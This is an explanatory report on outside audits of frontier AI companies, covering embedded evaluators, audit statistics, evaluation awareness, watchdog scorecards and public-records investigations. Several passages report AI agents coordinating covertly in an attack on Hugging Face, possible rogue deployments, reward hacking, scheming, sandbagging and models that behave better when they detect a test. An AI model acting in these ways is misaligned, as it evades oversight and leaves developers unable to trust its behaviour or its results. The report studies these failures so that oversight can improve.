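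METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents of February and March 2026 plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. It expected the robustness of potential rogue deployments to increase substantially in the following months. METR was judging what could have happened, and did not report that any such deployment had occurred.

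The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier agreements. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. They could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it thought the redacted material was highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledged that the report left out some interesting supporting details without a note.

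Any company could also have left the pilot without the public knowing, as long as it did so before approving information for release. This seems the most serious weakness, because a company that expected an embarrassing result would have had the most reason to leave, and readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and dropped out.

METR also acknowledged that, because it depends on good relations with the companies, it avoided inviting comparisons between them and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It stands by its conclusions, but the report is a poor guide to which of the four companies manages the risk best.

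### The embedded evaluators of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and said Anthropic was committing to the step immediately. Gyges replies that METR, unlike a bank's regulator, has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September.

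On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give METR this access and that METR would publish its results. Six METR employees work on Anthropic's premises with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Japanese article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, adds that they can use internal tools on almost the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. It also reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, which would be a clear advance on the March terms. Anthropic can still redact non-public information.

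The first results came three weeks later. METR had examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research, and had compared the private and public versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August. In public, Anthropic had described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. Only someone with both versions could have pointed out that the public statement was accurate but could be taken to mean 1.3.

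In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. Outside experts might interpret it differently, but they can't see it. Redactions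 had hardly mattered in the March review. Deeper access let METR answer a harder question, but the answer relied more on evidence that only insiders could examine.

The assessment doesn't fit neatly on Brundage and colleagues' scale either. METR had much more access than they describe for AAL-1, but it published within weeks, while they expect even an AAL-2 audit to take months.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is studying whether models might covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR, which can set its own priorities within the agreed access, is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. The non-profit laboratory Transluce is reviewing how well OpenAI's internal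 tests detect problems such as deception. Goodfire, which specialises in the internal workings of models, is working mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings.

Apollo and Transluce have described their conditions in the most detail, and these differ a good deal from METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
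|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, nearly as for the company's own risk team | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Redaction | Anthropic may redact non-public information | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redaction of non-public information; no published results on internal-only models |
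| May the evaluator disclose that redactions affected its conclusions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it and the assessors are credible, but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI offers each assessor "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on the evaluation's needs, whereas an employee can look around more freely. OpenAI also presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under that autumn's White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. This looks to Mowshowitz like a retreat, though perhaps a temporary one. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role resembles ordinary contract work.

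The assessors' descriptions support this criticism. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. This requirement probably discourages the conversations an evaluator would most want, because an employee with a serious worry may not want management to know about it.

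Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to describe the restrictions on Apollo as essential to the agreement.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Some of OpenAI's terms are worth copying. Transluce will publish a record of what access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it, which should make a narrow assessment easier to recognise. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full, unredacted findings,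 including those about internal-only models. The ban on publishing the findings about those models is harder to defend, since a model in internal use can cause harm long before its release.

Transluce was due to begin its six weeks in early December and plans a broader assessment with OpenAI in early 2027. Apollo's pilot will also run into the new year. It is therefore too early to say how much the restrictions will matter in practice.

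### Why companies limit access

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, argues that outside assessments complement internal safety work but cannot replace it, because a company's own teams know its systems best. It adds that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, that the lack of technical standards makes their results difficult to compare, and that repeating a company's tests takes a lot of time and computing power. The Forum therefore suggests matching the depth of an assessment to the risk. A limited check may be enough for a model far below a dangerous level of ability, while a model close to that level may warrant independent tests by other methods.

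This is sensible, but somebody has to judge how close a model is to the dangerous level. If the company makes that judgement alone, an error in its tests could also lead it to order too light a check. METR's doubts about whether Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold show that companies and evaluators can disagree on this point.

Secrecy is the more serious argument for limiting evaluators' access. Anthropic cites the danger of helping malicious actors and the need to protect commercially sensitive information, such as details of computing power and training. Each additional person with access makes a leak more likely. An evaluator who works with several developers might also carry ideas from one to another, even unintentionally, and METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's published protocols accordingly include a secure on-site environment, rules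 for discussions with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods.

Other industries manage similar risks while still letting auditors in. Brundage and colleagues describe companies that let a restricted "clean team" study a rival's secrets before a merger, but keep the team's members out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. AI developers could likewise have auditors work on site, issue them monitored computers, or divide the material among teams so that no one sees everything. Special hardware can also let an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but so far only on small systems not in commercial use.

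These precautions make it safer to show evidence to an evaluator, but they don't settle how much of it the public should see. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of auditing and verification. There is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies seldom make claims about this that an auditor could simply confirm or refute. Cotra thinks the field can't develop safety standards while it has to rely on opaque judgement. METR's November assessment gives this argument some support, because even people who had seen the evidence were unsure how to interpret it.

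According to METR, Anthropic said its redactions there were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a safety reason for secrecy if a faster race between developers is dangerous, but a company would also want to withhold such information for purely commercial reasons. A reader who can't see the redacted passages has to rely on METR to judge whether the safety reason justifies the redactions.

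## Why can an audit miss a serious problem?

An auditor with good access can still find nothing wrong with a dangerous system. The auditor may have run too few trials, tested under unrealistic conditions or examined the wrong version of the system. Or the model may have detected that it was being tested and behaved differently.

### Too few trials

Suppose an auditor gives an AI system 1,000 tasks and sees no serious failure. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean result in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the auditor can rule out any failure rate that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. For 1,000 runs, the highest rate that remains possible is

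*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

If an auditor runs a test 1,000 times and sees no failures, the 95% confidence upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. If people use the system a million times a day, that rate would mean about 3,000 failures daily. The true rate may be far lower, but the auditor can't tell from this test. To lower the limit to 10 failures a day, the auditor would need about 300,000 runs without a failure. That may be practical for short questions that a program can grade, but is unlikely to be for tasks that take hours or need an expert to judge.

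The 0.3% ceiling on the failure rate assumes independent runs and perfect marking. If the auditor used 50 prompts 20 times each, and the model tends to treat the same prompt in the same way, the test provides little more information than 50 independent runs, and the ceiling rises to about 6%. If the marker overlooks half of all failures, the ceiling roughly doubles.

Some known problems are so rare that an audit can miss them. OpenAI's Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found a form of cheating they call "calculator hacking" in about 35 of every 100,000 responses that GPT-5.4 gave to real users. At that rate, an auditor who checked 1,000 responses would have a 70% chance of seeing no cases.

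### Tests unlike real use

The 0.3% ceiling applies only to the kind of use the auditor sampled. Suppose all 1,000 test tasks were short, but in 5% of real uses the system works alone for hours. If it fails in a fifth of those long sessions, it will fail 10,000 times a day, more than three times the supposed maximum. Adding another million short tasks to the test wouldn't reveal these failures.

After several incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of a model that worked on long tasks. It then built new tests from the failures it had observed. It recommends that tests match real tasks in range and length.

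Williams and colleagues build their tests from conversations that people had with an earlier model. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. For misbehaviours whose frequency changed substantially between models, the method predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. It was less reliable at predicting how common each misbehaviour would be. Calculator hacking was 21 times as common as forecast, apparently because the simulation didn't reproduce the model's working environment closely enough.

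Outside auditors can't easily copy the method because companies usually cannot share private conversations with them, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues used public collections of chats instead and got weaker but still useful predictions.

### The wrong version or the wrong moment

An auditor who tests a model may learn little about the products built on it. According to *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, a model with excellent scores can fail once a company combines it with its own data and filters. Products also change after an audit. In its early work, the UK AI Security Institute suggested testing again after significant changes, such as linking a model to web search or letting customers retrain it.

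Other problems arise before the audit begins. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents coordinated for several days on a shared, unsanctioned message board in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Apollo Research argues that the problem arose too early for tests of a final version to catch it. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". But the incident shows only that late tests are insufficient, and an earlier test might have missed the problem too.

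Earlier versions of a model may also show signs of a problem that are absent from the final version. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) is mainly about "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. Partway through training, a model might write openly about deceiving its graders. Further training might stop it from writing such things without removing the goal. Apollo therefore wants outsiders to test intermediate versions, inspect training data and review how the developer responded to each warning sign.

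Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training. It also concedes that nobody has yet seen a schemer emerge outside experiments, so it isn't clear how to test for one even with perfect access. These assessments, which Apollo plans to carry out itself, can run alongside training, so they would at least not delay a release.

### Models that recognise a test

In a test of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would flatter a user's political views, the model replied, "I think you're testing me" (Fortune, 2025). Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It can bias results in either direction. A model may behave well because it thinks people are watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences.

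*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

A model that can recognise a test won't necessarily behave differently in one, and experiments on this have had mixed results. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages about being in a test, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Since o3 behaved better when its reasoning mentioned a test, an audit could underestimate how often it misbehaves.

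peralice (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, reported a larger effect in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, though from a quick experiment on one task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

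By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 25 models in which only five showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests in the two settings. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations. Unexpectedly, all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions. This effect might also explain peralice's result, because the added line hinted at what the test measured.

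How much test awareness distorts results seems to vary a lot between models, so auditors need to measure it each time. Companies don't always publish the information auditors would need to do this. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its automated behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, internal signs connected test awareness to a choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test. Declining seems better than issuing a clean result that nobody could interpret.

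### Models that recognise the tester

Models may also behave differently depending on who is testing them. For *User awareness in frontier models*, published by Transluce in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude 280 user identities. A quarter belonged to well-known people in AI, especially safety researchers. The rest were invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The researchers put each person's name, email address and occupation where Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would normally hold such details.

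They then gave Claude four kinds of task in which the user's identity should not have mattered. Claude had to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade other answers, and respond to requests that might be harmful. They tested each identity on 100 items per task.

The average effects were small. With well-known people in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident of solving the hard problems, and it gave grades 0.11 points lower out of 10. A few people produced much larger shifts. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude was 5 points less confident in its own behaviour and 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. Askell's identity also made 22 of 24 models from several companies less confident in their own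 behaviour, although the drop was statistically significant in only 16.

Older models often mentioned in their reasoning that they recognised the user. GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of its reasoning records and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The latest Claude and GPT models did so in fewer than 3%, though their behaviour still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%. The researchers could see only summaries of the Claude Sonnet models' reasoning, and these may have left out such remarks. But if the decline is real, auditors can no longer rely on a model's reasoning to reveal this kind of bias. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

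Shifts of one or two points would rarely change an audit's conclusion, and the study didn't test the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. Still, auditors who log in under their own names may be testing a slightly different model from the one customers use. Repeating some tests from ordinary accounts would be an easy way to check. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it hasn't detected that it is being audited. Steinhardt objected that random samples of ordinary use don't help anyone anticipate new problems.

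### Is black-box access enough?

Many of these weaknesses are worst for auditors with only black-box access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued against relying on such access at a time when outside audits of the leading models used little else. They argued that a finite number of queries can reveal failures but cannot guarantee their absence without further assumptions. *The limits of black box evaluations* gives the extreme example of a model that recognises test inputs and passes them to a separate component, which returns harmless answers. An auditor could try any number of those inputs and learn nothing about the rest of the model.

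Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to see the model's internal workings and the records of its development. With the internals, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure, instead of guessing. Access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot panders to users' politics. Without this access, the auditor can only try examples. If the model's internal activity contains no trace of whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that it won't pander.

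*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) was more favourable to black-box testing. It treated black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and noted that this access is less risky than deeper access and works on any kind of model. It also said the results were "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice.

Later work mainly adds that evaluation awareness, a model's sense that it is being tested, has undermined that guarantee. Chen, Ghersengorin and Conitzer (2025) argued that test designers must allow for systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically. By 2026 Apollo could cite measurements of this awareness. The o3 experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which ordinary users can't do. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken test awareness in 6.5% of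 cases, while the model mentioned it in only 0.8%. Apollo therefore argues that outside evaluators should normally get the same kinds of access as the company's own evaluators, including any tools for suppressing evaluation awareness.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examined how remote evaluators could get deeper access without exposing the developer's data. But deeper access has limits. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that methods for reading a model's internals were imperfect, and seeing the internals won't by itself correct a test that covers the wrong tasks.

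### Following the rules and being safe

A compliance audit checks whether a company followed its own rules or the law. Suppose a developer's rules require it to delay any model that scores above 50% on a test of hacking ability. The auditor confirms that the developer ran the test before release, that the model scored 40%, and that the right executive approved the launch. The company has complied, but the 50% limit may be too high, the test may leave out the most damaging attacks, or the model may have deliberately underperformed. An auditor could check every record correctly without considering any of these possibilities.

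A company with strict rules can fail a compliance audit and still be safer than a competitor that follows lax ones. If companies are penalized only for breaking their own rules, they have a reason to set weaker ones.

An auditor who only compares a company's conduct with its own rules can truthfully report full compliance even when those rules would not prevent a disaster. To judge whether the rules are good enough, an auditor needs a standard from outside the company, and Krywko reports that none yet exists for a rigorous audit of frontier AI. Auditors can still use their own judgement, as METR did when it found that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Such a finding reveals more about safety than a missing signature does, but a company can dispute it more easily. An audit's ability to catch serious problems therefore depends heavily on what laws such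 as Illinois's require auditors to check.

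## How do advocacy groups bring information about AI into the open?

Advocacy groups rarely have inside access to AI companies, so they work mostly with material that companies, governments and users have already released or that the law lets them demand. They grade companies, compare a company's conduct with its promises, request government records, count visible harms, and help legislators write bills.

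### Grading companies

A scorecard reduces hundreds of scattered documents to a grade that a journalist or legislator can use. In July, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The domains range from current harms, which includes scores on safety benchmarks, to "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

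The institute's staff gathered evidence from company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey of the companies. Seven outside experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave letter grades in the domains they knew about. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged those results to get an overall score.

| Company | Overall grade and score (A = 4.0) | Current harms | Existential safety | Answered the survey? |
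|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D− | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | C− | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | C− | F | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D− | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | No |

The ranking depends partly on which risks are counted. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would overtake Meta if companies were scored only on current harms, and six of the nine companies would fail if the score covered only existential safety. Advocates disagree about which risks matter most, with some working on discrimination or deepfakes and others on losing control of future systems. Weighting the six domains equally is a compromise between these priorities, and no evidence shows that it is the right one.

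Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that every expert gave a C or that some gave a B and others a D.

A low-scoring company could fairly object to being graded on whether it answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company could handle its models carefully and still oppose such a ban. These are only two of the ten indicators in one domain, so they can't have moved the overall grades much. But ignoring the survey also leaves the experts with less evidence. xAI answered the previous survey but not this one, and fell from fourth place to seventh. Not answering may have contributed, although reviewers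 also criticised large gaps in its safety tests.

The institute says it chose experts who had no conflicts of interest. One of them, Sneha Revanur, is president of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. Encode's general counsel has publicly disputed OpenAI's account of its compliance with California law. OpenAI still came second, so there is no obvious sign of unfair treatment, but a stricter conflict-of-interest rule would have excluded Revanur from grading OpenAI.

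Like the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the scorecard relies on companies to report truthfully. The Future of Life Institute also concedes that it can't easily distinguish poor safety practice from poor disclosure, so a careful but secretive company would get a low score.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with a different finding from the same report, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier pledges to pause development. This finding is more solid than any of the grades because anyone can compare the old and new pledges.

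### Checking companies against their promises

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, routinely compares the safety rules a company has published with the "system card" the company issues with each new model. Since January 2026, a discrepancy between them may also be illegal, because California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

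In February, Midas accused OpenAI of breaking California's new AI safety law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people or hides its abilities. Midas said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

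OpenAI replied that a model needed these safeguards only if it could also work alone for long periods, and that this one couldn't. It called the wording of its own framework "ambiguous" and admitted that it had no definitive test of that ability. Midas answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for working autonomously, but it couldn't prove that the newer model had the ability. Even if OpenAI's reading of its framework is correct, an important safeguard depended on something the company couldn't measure well.

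The next accusation was easier to check. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a framework that OpenAI published in May to comply with the law. OpenAI said it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The system cards for its next major releases, up to GPT-6 Astra in September, contained no tiers. Midas alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times during the year.

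OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explained how its practices fit specific regulations. According to Midas, the older framework doesn't assess loss of control. That is a serious omission for a company whose agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI may have assigned tiers privately. If so, the dispute would be about whether it had promised to publish them.

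California's attorney general has not publicly taken a side on these accusations. In February the office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Fortune (2026) reported that the Hugging Face attack led some experts to question again whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misaligned models.

On 16 November the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, as Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and breaking its own internal policies. These accusations resemble Midas's argument, but the title page cites unfair-competition and nuisance law, and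 the introduction mentions neither Midas nor SB 53. The attack is a more obvious cause of the suit than the complaints were. According to the introduction, OpenAI also admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which Midas could hardly have learned from system cards.

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* makes Midas's general case with episodes from four companies. In one, xAI said it would not deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a certain honesty test. A week later it released a model that scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher concludes that companies seem to set aside their commitments whenever these conflict with shipping a model. The episodes don't establish that, because Gallagher doesn't count the promises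 that companies kept. Critics of this kind of work often say that watchdogs select their evidence, but that objection doesn't answer a particular accusation, since a company that usually follows its framework can still have broken it once.

OpenAI apparently suspects that competitors are behind some of its critics. During its litigation with Elon Musk, it subpoenaed both Midas and Encode, according to The Decoder. Midas is unlikely to be a front for Musk, since it has also accused his company xAI, and its funding doesn't change the fact that the tiers are missing.

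Watchdogs and compliance auditors can only catch a company breaking its commitments if those commitments are specific. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with it. According to Gallagher, this framework is much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy and defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. Midas therefore wants minimum standards for what a framework must contain. Gallagher also reports the view of the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks the law's lack of detailed requirements may be a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best standards.

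### Requesting government records

When a public authority uses an AI system, outsiders can often demand documents under freedom-of-information laws, as both journalists and advocacy groups do. The best-known success is that of Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom. Its *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes more than 100 requests in a dozen countries for details of algorithms used to detect welfare fraud. Of the dozens of cities the newsroom contacted, only Rotterdam agreed to share its code.

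Rotterdam first sent the code, a list of the model's inputs, its own evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. Later, facing possible court action, it handed over the trained model. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent charts summarising each variable. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues report in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that they found real records, without names or phone numbers, in the source code of the file containing the charts. The city confirmed that it had disclosed these by accident. Collecting everything took nearly two years.

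From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients on 315 inputs, including age, language skills and caseworkers' impressions. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers each year. Investigators went into some of their homes and reportedly counted toothbrushes.

With the model on their own computers, the reporters could run a more thorough version of a paired test. To test for gender, they made two copies of the training data and recorded everyone in one copy as a man and everyone in the other as a woman. The model flagged women 1.25 times as often as men. When they did the same for language, the model flagged people with poor Dutch about 2.2 times as often as people with good Dutch. A made-up migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged.

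The method can also show when a suspicion is mostly wrong, such as the suspicion that people were penalized for having children. Parents were overrepresented in the high-risk group by a factor of about 1.7, but most of the difference came from other things that tend to go with being a parent, such as past relationships. When the reporters gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the figure was only 1.09.

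The model also performed poorly. Rotterdam's own evaluation found it only 50% better at finding fraud than random selection. Age affected the scores more than any other input, yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell told the reporters that the model was "essentially random guessing". This is a little harsh given the city's figure, but the model was a poor basis for searching people's belongings.

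Braun and colleagues at Lighthouse had the model but did not get the records of which people had actually committed fraud. They could therefore show that poor Dutch language skills raised a person's score, but not whether the model wrongly flagged these people more often than others. ProPublica, by contrast, had outcomes for COMPAS but not the model.

Rotterdam accepted the findings of bias and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city had already suspended the model in 2021, two years before the reporters published their investigation, after government-backed auditors criticised it. The reporters gave people who had been investigated a much better explanation of why, but for many it came years too late.

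Advocacy groups request records about algorithms from government agencies, often with little success. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, describes how the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, asked agencies about a fraud-detection product called Fraudcaster. Many agencies never replied. Some sent contracts that required the vendor to test the product but resisted releasing the test results, sometimes claiming they were proprietary.

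Rotterdam's openness brought it months of bad publicity, which cities that refused to release information mostly avoided. Officials elsewhere may have concluded that refusing is safer. Freedom of information laws are also of little use for learning about an AI company unless a public body holds its documents, because they apply to governments.

### Counting harm: the Grok images

In late December 2025, people on the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women and children in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could count them.

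For *Grok Unleashed*, a study for the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 of Grok's images without filtering them by content and used a Google model to classify them. A check of 100 images by hand gave similar proportions. About 2% of the images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, most of whom were not undressed. Bouchaud looked through these images by hand and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal clothing, some of them very young.

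The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had made. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised and estimated from this that Grok had made 3,002,712 sexualised images in total, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) published that estimate in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, alongside one that they had made separately for the New York Times.

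| Who counted | Images examined | What they counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire, such as bikinis or underwear | 53% | None |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | People in sexual positions, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65% | 3.0 million |
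| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million |

With a random sample of 20,000, chance would shift the Center's total of 3,002,712 by only about 30,000 either way, but that is enough to make the last digits meaningless. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less certain because it is based on 101 images in the sample. Chance alone could put that figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

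The Center's count depends far more on its definition of a sexualized image than on chance. A bikini is enough to qualify, and Particle's *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that the Center did not assess whether the people shown had consented, so the three million images are not necessarily all abusive. But the Times used a narrower category and a different method and still found 1.8 million in nine days, so the scale isn't in serious doubt. AI Forensics takes money from Open Society Foundations, Luminate and Limelight Foundation, which may well influence what it studies. The best answer to suspicion about these donors is that the Times, which doesn't have those funders, found the same kind of problem.

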